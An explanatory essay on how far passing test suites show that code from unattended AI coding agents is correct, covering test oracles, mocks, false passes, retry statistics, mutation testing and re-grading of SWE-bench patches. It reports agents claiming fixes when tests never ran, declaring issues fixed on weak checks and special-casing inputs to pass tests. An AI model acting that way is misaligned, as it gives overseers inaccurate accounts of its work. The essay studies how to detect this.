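# Whether passing tests can verify code that AI agents write unattended, and where mocked API tests mislead

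## What a passing test suite records, and the inference drawn from it

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a repository (a project's code and its history), edits files and runs commands to finish a programming task. A programmer can approve each step or leave the agent to work unattended, with no one watching or approving the steps between the request and the finished change. The result is usually a pull request, a proposed change that goes through checks and review before someone merges it into the shared code. It arrives with a report that the tests passed, which is often the main evidence anyone has about the change, because nobody saw the work happen. How much passing tests show about code is an old question in software testing, and it is harder to answer now that the same agent often writes both the code and the tests.

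### From request to pull request

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, part of the manual for the company's coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the result, repeating these phases until the task is complete. If the agent is told to fix some failing tests, it might run the tests to see what fails, read the error output, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. Each result goes back into the model's input and shapes the next step.

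Services that run agents in the background control where this loop runs, what starts it and when it stops. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, that agent gets its own temporary machine, where it can change the code and run tests and linters (programs that flag suspect or untidy code), and it can open exactly one pull request per task. A person, a schedule or an event such as a new bug report can start it, and a session lasts at most 59 minutes. Other arrangements have no such time limit. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes routines that run unattended until someone turns them off, with each task ending when it meets its goal.

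An agent on its own needs some rule for when to stop. Claude stops when the work looks done, Anthropic's *Best practices* explains, and without a check that it can run, the look of the thing is all it has to go on. That can be a poor guide. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports on 1,750 runs across 50 tasks and four models, in which one model submitted work every single time and an external check accepted 44% of it. So Anthropic advises users to supply something that returns a pass or a fail. The agent then does the work, runs the check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. A test suite, the set of automated tests that a project runs against its code, is the obvious candidate. Users can also make the check binding, with a script that blocks the session from ending while tests still fail, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive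 blocks. (So "the agent finished" does not strictly imply "the tests passed", even there.)

Other companies have built in the same stopping rule at different points. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced an agent whose model had learned, through reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, to run tests repeatedly until they passed. Spotify uses an agent to make changes across thousands of software components. Its *Background Coding Agents* explains that the system formats, builds and tests the code before opening a pull request, and does not open one if any check fails.

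The loop ends on a pass because people designed it to, and this affects what the pass is worth. Passing an exam on the first attempt shows something different from passing it after retaking the same paper with the wrong answers marked each time. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that once a model has used a test result to revise its code, that test has helped to select the code and can no longer count as unseen validation. It is still good evidence that the final version passes that particular test.

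### What is inside a test

Take a small online shop. In the evening a developer gives an agent this request: write a checkout function that adds up the basket, charges the customer's card through an outside payment service, marks the order as paid if the charge succeeds, and leaves it unpaid if the service declines the card. By morning a pull request is waiting. It contains the function, a file of new tests and a note that all tests pass. One of the tests reads:

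```python
def test_checkout_charges_the_basket_total():
    payments = MockPayments(answer="approved")
    basket = [Item("book", cents=1200), Item("pen", cents=300)]
    checkout(basket, payments)
    assert payments.amount_charged == 1500
```

The first line names the test. The second creates a stand-in payment service that returns "approved" for any request and records the amount. The third fills a basket, and the fourth runs the agent's function on it. The last line is the assertion, which compares what the code did with what the test's author expected. The test passes if the function charged 1,500 cents and fails otherwise.

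In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) divide every test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which is whatever supplies the expected answer. The first three are usually easy to arrange, but the oracle is hard. Their example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false". To check that answer, a tester must already know that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. That rule is easy to find, but for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

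An assertion and its oracle are easy to confuse because only the assertion is visible. The figure 1500 would look the same whether a person had added up the two prices as the request requires or the agent had run its own function and pasted in the result. Mughal and Bilal therefore ask where an oracle gets its authority, meaning what one would cite to defend its verdict. An oracle taken from a specification can expose a fault in the existing code. An oracle taken from the code accepts whatever the code does now, so it will catch later changes in behaviour but miss existing bugs.

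The stand-in on the second line is a test double, which is anything that replaces a real dependency during a test. Programmers would usually call this one a mock, in the everyday sense of a double whose answers the author writes into the test, and many use the word for every kind of double. In stricter terminology, it is a stub, or a spy because it also records the amount, and a "mock" is only a double that itself checks whether it received the expected calls. A double is useful here because a real call would need a network and credentials, and could charge somebody's card every time the tests ran. An unattended agent may also be unable to make the call. When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked and could not reach outside APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another's services. OpenAI added optional access the following month.

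The example is a unit test, which checks one small piece of code, usually a single function, separately from the rest of the system. An integration test runs several pieces together, such as the checkout function with a real database behind it. Most teams run both through continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the project and runs its test suite automatically whenever someone proposes a change, then shows the result on the pull request. A green mark there means only that the tests the service ran finished without a failure on that version of the code, in that environment.

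### Plausible changes and correct ones

Researchers in automated program repair faced this gap well before language models could write code. Their programs generated candidate fixes for a bug, ran the tests on each one and kept those that passed. Since nothing more was known about these fixes, the field called them plausible. A change is plausible if it passes a given test suite, and correct if it does what was requested under all the conditions in which the program has to work.

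Wu and colleagues point out that a change can be plausible under a small test suite and fail a larger one. A change is correct if it meets the requirement, even if it differs from the human developer's fix. Wu and colleagues cite a set of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed textually from the developers' own.

Code can pass its tests and still be incorrect. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from three repair systems. The best known, GenProg, searched through edits to a program and scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. Earlier work had credited GenProg with fixing 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found that it had produced correct patches for only 2.

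The shortfall was partly due to the checks, some of which tested only whether the program exited with code 0, the conventional signal for "no error", and not what it printed. For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch gave the right output even on the suite's own inputs. Of 110 GenProg patches that did give the right outputs, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. If the faulty behaviour is in a feature that the tests barely exercise, removing the feature makes the failing test pass. It also removes something users wanted, and some deletions opened new security holes.

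A process that stops at the first change a test suite accepts can stop at any change the suite fails to distinguish from the right one. This applies to current models as well as to GenProg, but GenProg's numbers should not be carried over, because current models read the request and write far better code than a search of that kind could. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the same problem in multi-agent repair pipelines, where a patch can pass every functional check while leaving the original vulnerability in place or adding another. Spotify worries about three outcomes from its own agent: no pull request, a pull request that fails CI, and one that passes CI but does the wrong thing. It ranks the last as the most serious because such changes are hard to spot in review when they arrive across thousands of components.

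A false pass is a wrong change that passes the suite. The checkout test above would allow several. A function that marked the order as paid without waiting to confirm that the charge had succeeded would pass, because the mock approves every charge. So would a function that charged 1,500 cents for every basket. A competent agent is unlikely to write the second, but the first is an ordinary mistake.

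False passes are particularly harmful in an unattended loop, where a failure sends the agent back to work and a pass lets it stop. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, calls a false pass the most dangerous output an oracle can produce, because the agent trusts it. In one case from the project, the test runner had no expected result for a test and silently skipped it. In another, a pointer test kept passing while a multiplication instruction was broken. The test used the same wrong formula for array positions when it wrote values and when it read them back, so it found every value where it looked.

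### Dijkstra's remark

The best-known statement about the limits of testing comes from *Notes on Structured Programming*, where the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing a program can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" People usually quote the line alone, as a quip. In the original, which he first dated August 1969, it is a corollary of an argument about a piece of hardware.

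Dijkstra's university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications (about 18 quadrillion), at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. The machine would also perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so the circuit had to get all of them right. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct without looking at how it is built.

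He also calculated how a program's size affects its chance of being correct. If each component is correct with probability p, a program of N components is correct with probability roughly p^N. With p at 99% and a hundred components, that is about 37%. The whole program can therefore remain very doubtful even when every component has passed its tests.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying them all, and that even when the inputs are infinite, tests establish the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. A function of two yes-or-no settings has four possible inputs, so four tests with the right expected answers prove it correct, provided that nothing else affects the result. Checkout can't be tested exhaustively, because baskets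 can be any length and the payment service can approve, decline, answer late or not answer. A test suite can still give good reason for confidence in it.

### Five premises between "the tests pass" and "merge it"

A developer who finds a pull request with passing tests in the morning and merges it is inferring from those tests that the code is fit to merge. Jarmak opens with a similar scene, in which an agent has finished, the tests pass, and a reviewer is looking at a compact list of changed lines. He observes that this record may not establish whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. OpenAI said in its Codex announcement that it was essential for users to review all agent-written code by hand before integrating it, so it did not present passing tests as sufficient either.

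According to Wu and colleagues, whether passing tests show that a program is correct depends on which behaviours the suite covers, whether its expected outcomes are valid, and the environment in which it runs. A decision to merge requires somewhat more, since a team can have reasons to refuse a change that works. The full inference has five premises.

1. The tests ran and reached the changed code. The suite included the checkout tests, skipped none of them, and executed the lines that the agent wrote.
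2. The tests would have failed had the code been wrong. If the function charged the wrong amount, or marked an order as paid after the service declined the card, at least one assertion would have caught it.
3. The expected answers came from the request and not from the code. The test expects 1500 because the request was to charge the basket's total, and 1200 and 300 make 1500.
4. The test doubles behave as the real services do. Sent the same request, the payment company's servers would answer as the mock answers.
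5. What the tests check is all that matters to the merge. Nothing outside them, such as the handling of card details, the speed of the function on a busy day or whether the next programmer can follow it, would be a reason to hold the change back.

If any of these premises is false, a passing suite is not a sufficient reason to merge. The change may still be good, since a correct checkout function can come with tests that check nothing. The pull request shows the same green mark either way, so finding out which premises hold requires other evidence.

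## How much confidence a pass gives, in numbers

A green mark raises the chance that a change is correct, and the size of the rise depends on how often correct and wrong changes earn one. Suppose an agent produces a large batch of changes. Let p be the share of them that are correct, s the chance that a correct change passes the suite, and f the chance that a wrong one does. A fraction ps of the batch is then correct and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. Every passing change falls into one of these two groups, so the chance that a passing change is correct is

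P = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If an agent is right 60% of the time and the test suite never rejects a correct change, then p = 0.6 and s = 1. If 30% of wrong changes pass, P is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 83%. If only 5% of them pass, P is 97%. For every 100 changes the agent writes, a developer who merges all that pass would merge 12 wrong ones with the first suite and 2 with the second.

P depends as much on the agent as on the suite. Even with the better suite, P falls from 97% to 69% if the agent gets only one change in ten right.

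An audit of passing changes measures 1 − P, the share of them that are wrong, which is easily mistaken for f. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that at least 26% of the patches they examined were wrong, although all had passed hidden tests (tests the agent cannot see while it works). At the low end, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports 4 wrong patches among 216 that passed the tests of small debugging tasks but differed from the reference fix. Putting the first audit's 26% into the formula as f, with p at 0.6, would give a P of 85%, although that audit showed that P was at most 74%.

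The value of s can also be below 1, because tests sometimes reject correct code. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the tasks they judged had a test that rejects some correct fix, often because it requires behaviour that the request never mentions. With f at 30%, lowering s from 1 to 0.8 only reduces P from 83% to 80%. Rejecting correct fixes does more harm in an unattended loop, where the agent discards a correct fix and keeps trying until something else passes.

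Even with a fixed suite, f changes with the model, so a team that switches models has to measure it again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 older models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, using a much larger test suite to judge correctness. Among wrong programs, 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o passed the original tests. Presumably the stronger model's mistakes are closer to right, so crude tests miss them. A pass from the stronger model can still be more trustworthy, because that model makes fewer mistakes. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, P would be 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

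### Trying until something passes

So far each change has had one attempt. Suppose instead that an agent can retry, and that it faces 1,000 tasks. It can solve half of them, and 80% of its attempts at those are correct, while every attempt at the other half is wrong. A correct attempt always passes the tests, each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and the agent stops work on a task at the first pass.

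| Attempts allowed per task | Correct changes accepted | Wrong changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 30 | 93% |
| 2 | 476 | 55 | 90% |
| 5 | 494 | 119 | 81% |
| 10 | 494 | 207 | 70% |
| 20 | 494 | 327 | 60% |

The suite is equally strict in every row, but the number of chances to pass an impossible task by mistake changes. Twenty wrong attempts all fail with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, so the other 64% of impossible tasks end in a false pass. Attempts after the fifth add almost no passes on solvable tasks.

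In this example, one failed attempt raises the chance that the task is impossible from 50% to 83%, and a second raises it to 96%. A pass on the first attempt is therefore correct 93% of the time, a pass on the second 75%, and a pass on the third only 39%. The final test report looks the same in all three cases. Jarmak recommends recording the number of attempts with the verdict, because retrying until a pass without recording the tries hides that the result is the best of several.

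Retrying does not lower P on any single task. Iyengar proves that N independent attempts at a task end in an accepted, correct change with probability P × (1 − (1 − A)^N), where A = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that one attempt passes. As N grows, this probability approaches P but never exceeds it. The table shows a decline because, with more attempts, a larger share of the accepted changes comes from tasks whose P is zero.

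*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is mainly about this ceiling. If a strong model's first attempts are right more often than a weak model's passing attempts, the weak model can never catch up by retrying until an answer passes the tests, as some people at the time hoped it could. Stroebl and colleagues also generated 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, awarding one point for an accepted correct program and subtracting points for an accepted wrong one. When a wrong program lost four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even ignoring the cost of computing. By the same scoring, the agent in the table should stop after one attempt, and ten attempts do more harm than good. Those models are long out of date and the exercises are short, so the exact optimum means little now, but the ceiling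 applies to any checker that sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

Two features of the example are less certain. The first is its clean split between solvable and impossible tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found that most HumanEval tasks clustered at these two extremes. But Zhang and colleagues, working with real repositories, found that between 19% and 36% of passing patches were wrong at every level of difficulty, from tasks where only one of a model's eight attempts passed to tasks where all eight did. If that pattern is typical, a pass on an easy task is less reliable than the table suggests, and reliability falls more slowly with further attempts.

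The other is independence between attempts. A coding agent reads the error message before it tries again, which may lead it to the right answer sooner, or to code that works for little beyond the tested cases. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) followed runs of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent, past the first test that the agent ran and passed. In 25–34% of such runs the patch was wrong at that point, yet only 2–6% reached a correct one later. Making the agent continue after a pass would therefore fix few of these patches.

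Iyengar suggests using a small set of tasks with known answers to estimate how often the agent is right and how often the checker is wrong, then using the formula to choose the number of attempts. On tasks outside that set, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

### The rule of three

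When n tests are drawn independently from real uses, f can be calculated. If a change fails on a fraction r of those uses, each test passes with probability 1 − r, so all n pass with probability (1 − r)^n. A change that fails on 1% of uses passes 300 such tests 5% of the time.

The same expression gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run. Setting (1 − r)^n equal to 0.05, and using the fact that ln(1 − r) is close to −r for small r, gives r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n tests run without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean tests give a bound of 1%. The "95%" means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, all 300 tests would pass at most one time in twenty.

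Even after that clean run, a shop with 10,000 orders a day could be mishandling 100 of them, because the bound is only 1%. The bound limits how often the change fails but doesn't show that the change is correct. A fault that affects one order in 10,000 has a 97% chance of going undetected in 300 random tests.

*Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) calculates that 45 passing tests give 90% confidence in a success rate of at least 95%. Hamlet thought this number suspiciously low because it ignores the size of the program. Stricter targets require far more tests. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calculates that 99% confidence in fewer than one failure per million uses takes about 4.6 million passing tests. For flight control, the target may be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, which would take 1.14 million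 years of testing on a single machine, according to *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli). A web shop needs far less testing. If it handles 3,000 randomly chosen past orders correctly, that gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a thousand, provided there is a way to get the right answer for each order.

### Why an ordinary suite does not qualify

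The rule holds only if the tests are independent draws from real use. A developer who writes 300 tests by hand chooses the cases that come to mind, and these can all exercise the same few parts of the program. Writing more tests, or writing them more carefully, doesn't fix this. Hamlet and Taylor considered a tester who divides a program's inputs into 100 classes by its specification and tries one input from each. Even if such tests are about as good as random ones, when all 100 pass the tester can be highly confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 1 in 25.

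Hamlet compares the problem to drawing balls from an urn to learn their colour. The urn holds both brass and steel balls, but they are drawn with a magnet, so every ball comes out silver. He was describing the inner parts of a program, which may receive the same value however much the program's inputs vary. For example, if the checkout function is tested on 300 randomly chosen baskets with a mock that approves every charge, the code that handles the payment service's answer runs 300 times on the same answer.

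Sampling from real use has its own difficulties. Hamlet notes that historical files come close to the right distribution for a payroll program, but a new feature has no history. A program may also consist largely of special cases, so good behaviour on common inputs implies nothing about rare ones. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) have since used machine learning theory to bound the number of random tests after which further tests are unlikely to reach untested behaviour. This helps testers decide when to stop, though the answer still depends on where the inputs come from.

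The rule of three also fails when an agent edits code until the tests pass. Suppose the first version of a checkout function fails 6 of 300 randomly drawn orders, which suggests a failure rate of about 2%. The agent adds a special case for each of the six, and all 300 now pass. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 1%, but it is still about 2% on new orders because the agent never fixed the underlying cause. A better agent would fix the cause, but its test results would look the same. Hamlet made this point by imagining a hostile programmer who knows which tests are coming and adjusts the program to pass them without making it correct.

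The rule applies again, within limits, when the code gets fresh tests after the last edit. Butler and Finelli treat each repair as the start of a new program, whose reliability needs its own evidence. But if the agent produces another version after every failure, and each version is tested on 300 new orders, the chance that a faulty version eventually passes grows with each attempt. A version that fails on 1% of orders has a 5% chance of passing all 300. If the agent submits up to twenty such versions, the chance that one of them passes is about 64%, the same as for the impossible tasks.

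### Tests aimed at likely faults

Targeted tests can find faults that random tests are likely to miss. If the payment service declines one card in fifty, six randomly drawn orders will include no decline 89% of the time. A programmer who suspects a fault in how the code handles declines can expose it with one test that uses a declined card. Hamlet and Taylor accept this, and their simulations showed a clear advantage for divided-up tests when the divisions isolate places where failures are likely. They suggest concentrating on code with a history of failure, late design changes and routines their author is uneasy about.

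How much the finished program improves when tests target suspected faults depends on how accurate the suspicions are. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) shows this with a small hypothetical example. A program has one large fault, which causes failures in 1% of uses, and five small ones that cause failures in 0.1% each. The tester has six tests, repairs whatever they expose, and wants to cut the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1% or less. That requires finding either the large fault or all five small ones. Six random tests drawn from real use succeed 6% of the time. Tests certain to hit the five small faults succeed every time. If each of those five tests has only a 70% chance of hitting its fault, the success rate drops to 18%, and at 50% it is 4%, worse than random testing. If four of the tests are certain to hit but the fifth almost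 always misses, the success rate is 2%.

The aimed tests still left a lower failure rate on average in all of these cases, at worst 1.24% against 1.44% for random tests. So the example is not a reason to give them up, and in a real program the large fault may be the one a good tester suspects. But a tester in the example who found four of the five faults would have had a very productive round of testing and most likely still missed the target without knowing it. Frankl and colleagues conclude that aimed tests cannot demonstrate the reliability they have achieved. A team that wants to estimate how often its checkout fails also needs to test a random sample of orders.

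## Whether the tests ran and would have caught a fault

A test can catch a fault only in code it runs. Making sure the test ran is harder than it sounds, because the test runner (the program that finds and runs the tests and reports the results) often uses the project's own code, so an agent's edit can break the runner before any test begins.

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, documents this in two well-known Python projects. One is Django, a framework for building websites. An agent edited the function `call_command` and used a name in it without importing it, so every call crashed. Django's test runner calls the same function as it starts, so the two test suites that the agent had to pass never reached their selected tests. Gao records both results as unknown, since neither test had passed or failed. The agent, which ran on the small model Devstral Small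 2, claimed a fix anyway. Three runs of another small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, also broke start-up on this issue but ended without claiming success. To find out whether the agents' versions would have passed, Gao restored the original function for start-up only, then put the agents' versions back before the tests began. All four versions failed both tests.

The other project is pytest, which is a test runner. While trying to correct the mode of a file object, Qwen changed a neighbouring function and deleted its return value. pytest uses that function during start-up, so it crashed before any of the four final checks ran. This time the agent did not claim to have finished. When Gao restored only the deleted return value, pytest started normally and three of the checks passed, but the one for the requested fix failed.

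These cases come from 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks, which Gao chose for their relevance to this kind of failure. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones. The cases show that the failure happens, but not how often. Anyone reading the logs would have noticed it, because the runner produced an error each time. In an unattended run nobody reads the logs, so a pipeline could miss the failure if it checks only that no failures were reported, rather than waiting for a report that named tests passed.

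Some failures to run are harder to notice. Gao also examined a debugging script that uses npm to start JavaScript tests. With npm deliberately missing, the script could still report that all tests were clean when neither test had started. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) overhauled SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks that AI companies use to compare their agents, and found related defects. On small test files, one tool started up to 128 parallel workers and crashed with the message "no tests ran". The program that read the test logs dropped failures on 47 tasks. In some runs, the tests ran on the wrong code. Python saves compiled copies of source files and reuses a copy if the source file's size and timestamp have not changed. After an agent set its edits aside with git and restored them, the size and timestamp still matched those recorded in the saved copy,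 so the grader tested the old version.

Jarmak separates whether the checks ran reliably on the intended version of the code from whether they could detect a fault (the adequacy of the oracle). The distinction is useful because better tests don't help if the test runner never starts.

Even when the test machinery works, a pass covers only the tests that someone chose to run. In another of Gao's pytest tasks, a lookup accepted a category of warning and all its subcategories, and both models changed it to accept only exact matches. The change passed the two tests that the agents could see, and both declared the issue fixed. But it fails existing tests elsewhere in pytest's suite, so running the whole suite would have caught the fault without any new tests.

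### Coverage and detection

After a run, a coverage tool can show which lines the tests executed. That settles whether a test reached the changed code, but a test can execute a line without checking what the line did. A four-line function from the online shop shows the difference. The request was that orders of 50.00 or more ship free and all others pay 4.95, with amounts in cents:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
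    if total >= 5000:
        return 0
    return 495
```

Suppose the suite has two tests. One asserts that the fee on 6,000 cents is 0, and the other that the fee on 2,000 cents is 495. Together they execute every line and take both branches, so the coverage tool reports 100%, and it would still do so if someone deleted both assertions.

Mutation testing measures detection directly. A tool runs the suite on the original code to confirm that it passes, then makes a copy of the code with one small planted fault, called a mutant, and runs the suite again on the copy. If any test fails, the suite has detected the fault. If they all pass, the mutant has survived. The tool repeats this with many small faults, and the share that the suite detects is its mutation score. Four faults are enough for this function:

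| Planted fault | Fee on 6,000 (should be 0) | Fee on 2,000 (should be 495) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `<` | 495 | 0 | Detected |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 1 | 495 | Detected |
| `return 495` becomes `return 0` | 0 | 0 | Detected |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 0 | 495 | Survives |

The score is 75%. The surviving fault makes the code charge 4.95 to a customer whose order is exactly 50.00, an ordinary mistake for a programmer or a model to make. A third test, on 5,000 cents, detects it, although coverage was already 100% without that test.

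A mutant can survive even a strong test suite if the change doesn't affect the program's behaviour. For example, changing `total >= 5000` to `total > 4999` has no effect when amounts are whole cents, so no test could detect it. Someone has to recognise these harmless changes, and the tool has to rerun tests for every mutant, so the method takes much more time and effort than measuring coverage.

Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, used a form of mutation testing on eleven open-source Java projects. The yes-or-no decisions in these projects had 51,382 possible outcomes, two for each decision. For every outcome that the tests covered, a tool forced the decision to go the other way and reran the tests that had reached it. No test failed for 18% of the covered outcomes. The true share of unchecked outcomes is somewhat smaller, because about a third of the changes in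 a sample of 22 such cases didn't affect the program's results. Still, in code that depended on these unchecked outcomes, other planted faults were 12 to 55 percentage points more likely to escape the tests.

In half of the sample, detecting the change took a new input, so stronger assertions would not have been enough. One method in the study reports whether two time intervals touch without overlapping. Its test tried a touching pair, 0–10 and 10–20, and an overlapping pair, 0–10 and 5–20. If the tool forces the "do they touch?" decision to yes for the overlapping pair, the method goes on to check for overlap, finds one and still returns the right answer. A pair with a gap between them, 0–10 and 15–20, exposes the change. It also catches a realistic bug, in which someone writes "ends at or before the other's start" instead of "ends exactly at the other's start". A coverage report would not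 show that this input is missing, because the input exercises no new branch.

### The old bug as a planted fault

When the task is to fix a bug, the bug itself is a realistic fault to try a new test on. A fail-before check runs the new test on the old code to confirm that it fails there. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, applied this to the checks that agents chose to run during 643 runs on 110 tasks. They replayed each passing check on the original buggy code and on the developer's fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46% gave no information about whether the bug was gone. In their example, a date-formatting routine mishandles regional settings, and an agent writes a test that the output is a string, which was already true before the fix.

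A check like that can still show that an edit broke nothing else. But in 23.8% of the runs without any feedback from the researchers, the agent submitted a patch after passing only checks that were irrelevant to the bug. Telling the agent that its test also passed on the old code cut the share of such runs by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to think about the evidence. The number of successful repairs did not detectably change, and on a second model this feedback did no better than the reminder. Even when it doesn't lead to a fix, the feedback lets whoever reads the result see how little the pass shows about the bug.

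A fail-before check covers only one fault, but a suite has to guard against many. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked six agents to write complete test suites for 165 applications from detailed specifications. They then ran the suites on versions of the applications with planted faults, on average 74 per application, each of which violated one requirement. Claude Opus 5's suites detected the most faults (55.5%), followed by GPT-6 Astra's (50.1%). The other four agents' suites each detected less than 40%.

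Most of the individual tests were correct, with an average of 88% passing on the reference program. But the suites were too small and tried too few combinations of inputs. For example, one specification required a command to accept several file paths, and a planted fault made the program ignore the second path. GPT-5.6 Sol's test tried only one path, so it could not catch the fault. Egashira and colleagues refined their faults until most of them made exactly one test fail in a reference suite that typically had hundreds, so the 55% score here is not comparable with the 75% for the delivery function or with scores from ordinary mutation tools. Still, the score suggests that a long list of sensible, passing tests can leave many of a program's requirements unchecked.

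### Program repair before language models

Planted faults show what a test suite could miss, but how many faults it does miss also depends on the mistakes that programs and agents make. Researchers began counting those mistakes in earlier repair systems. When Qi and colleagues re-examined one such system, GenProg, in 2015, they also found an earlier version of the problem in Gao's start-up cases. Wu and colleagues report that some of the programs under repair were versions of the PHP interpreter, and that the patched interpreter was used to help decide whether its own tests passed.

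In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues used one set of tests to guide repairs and an independently written set to grade them (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*). Patches often passed the guiding tests but failed the independent ones, a problem called overfitting. Patches guided by stronger tests tended to do better on the independent tests. Novice human programmers also overfitted, so having a human write the patch does not rule it out.

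Long and Rinard, whose work Wu and colleagues also review, later examined all the patches that two repair systems could have produced. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the systems search more widely reduced the number of correct repairs, because they often reached a wrong patch first. Like GenProg's numbers, these ratios do not carry over to language models, for which there are newer counts.

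### Re-grading agents' patches

Most of the newer counts use SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader runs hidden tests from the developer's pull request. Some of these tests fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's change, and the rest must keep passing. Two popular subsets are SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

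In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write additional tests and ran them on the developer's fix and on each agent's patch that had passed the original tests. When a patch and the fix behaved differently, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. One issue was a request for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test had gaps in both. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each input separately, then stopped with an error if the inputs no longer had the same length. It therefore passed the original test but failed when only x had a gap.

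The researchers found weak tests in 23 tasks on Lite and 26 on Verified. Of the patches that had passed those tasks, 28.4% on Lite and 15.7% on Verified were wrong. The researchers also fixed the program that reads the test logs, which had mistaken stray messages for test names. This alone exposed 64 wrong patches on Lite and 79 on Verified. In all, 345 patches had wrongly counted as passes.

The correction changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 of the 45 on Verified (24.4%). These percentages are not error rates. Agents near the top had similar scores, so small corrections reordered them. The leader on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, into a tie with the runner-up.

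Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively in *SWE-ABS*. They first wrote tests for lines related to each fix that the existing tests had not executed. Then, borrowing from mutation testing, they used a language model to produce wrong patches that passed all the original tests, and generated new tests to reject them. This strengthened the test suites of half the tasks on Verified, about 250, compared with the 26 found a year earlier. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

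Some of those rejections are open to dispute. In one Django task, the developer's fix converts a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they fail if the password is a number. The difference in behaviour is real, but the issue asked for a change in how Django starts another program, and a reader could argue that numeric passwords were not part of the request. The researchers included a step to loosen tests that demanded the developer's exact implementation. Even so, the share of wrong patches depends partly on how broadly one interprets a request, so 20% is better treated as an estimate than as a count.

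Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule in their audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a script's output confirmed the verdict. The script had to give the same output on the original code and on the developer's fix, and a different output on the patch. One patch to the data-analysis library pandas passed every test but ignored an option, `into`, that had worked before.

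This rule catches only behaviour that a patch broke and misses incomplete fixes, so the 26% of passing patches found wrong is a minimum. Another 37.3% of the 1,854 distinct passing patches were undetermined, because the two models did not both call them correct. Of the 432 tasks with any passing patch, 224 had at least one that was wrong. Some of the "wrong" verdicts may be mistaken, however. Two of the researchers checked 15 of them without knowing the label, and one agreed with only 10 and the other with only 12. All of the patches came from a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

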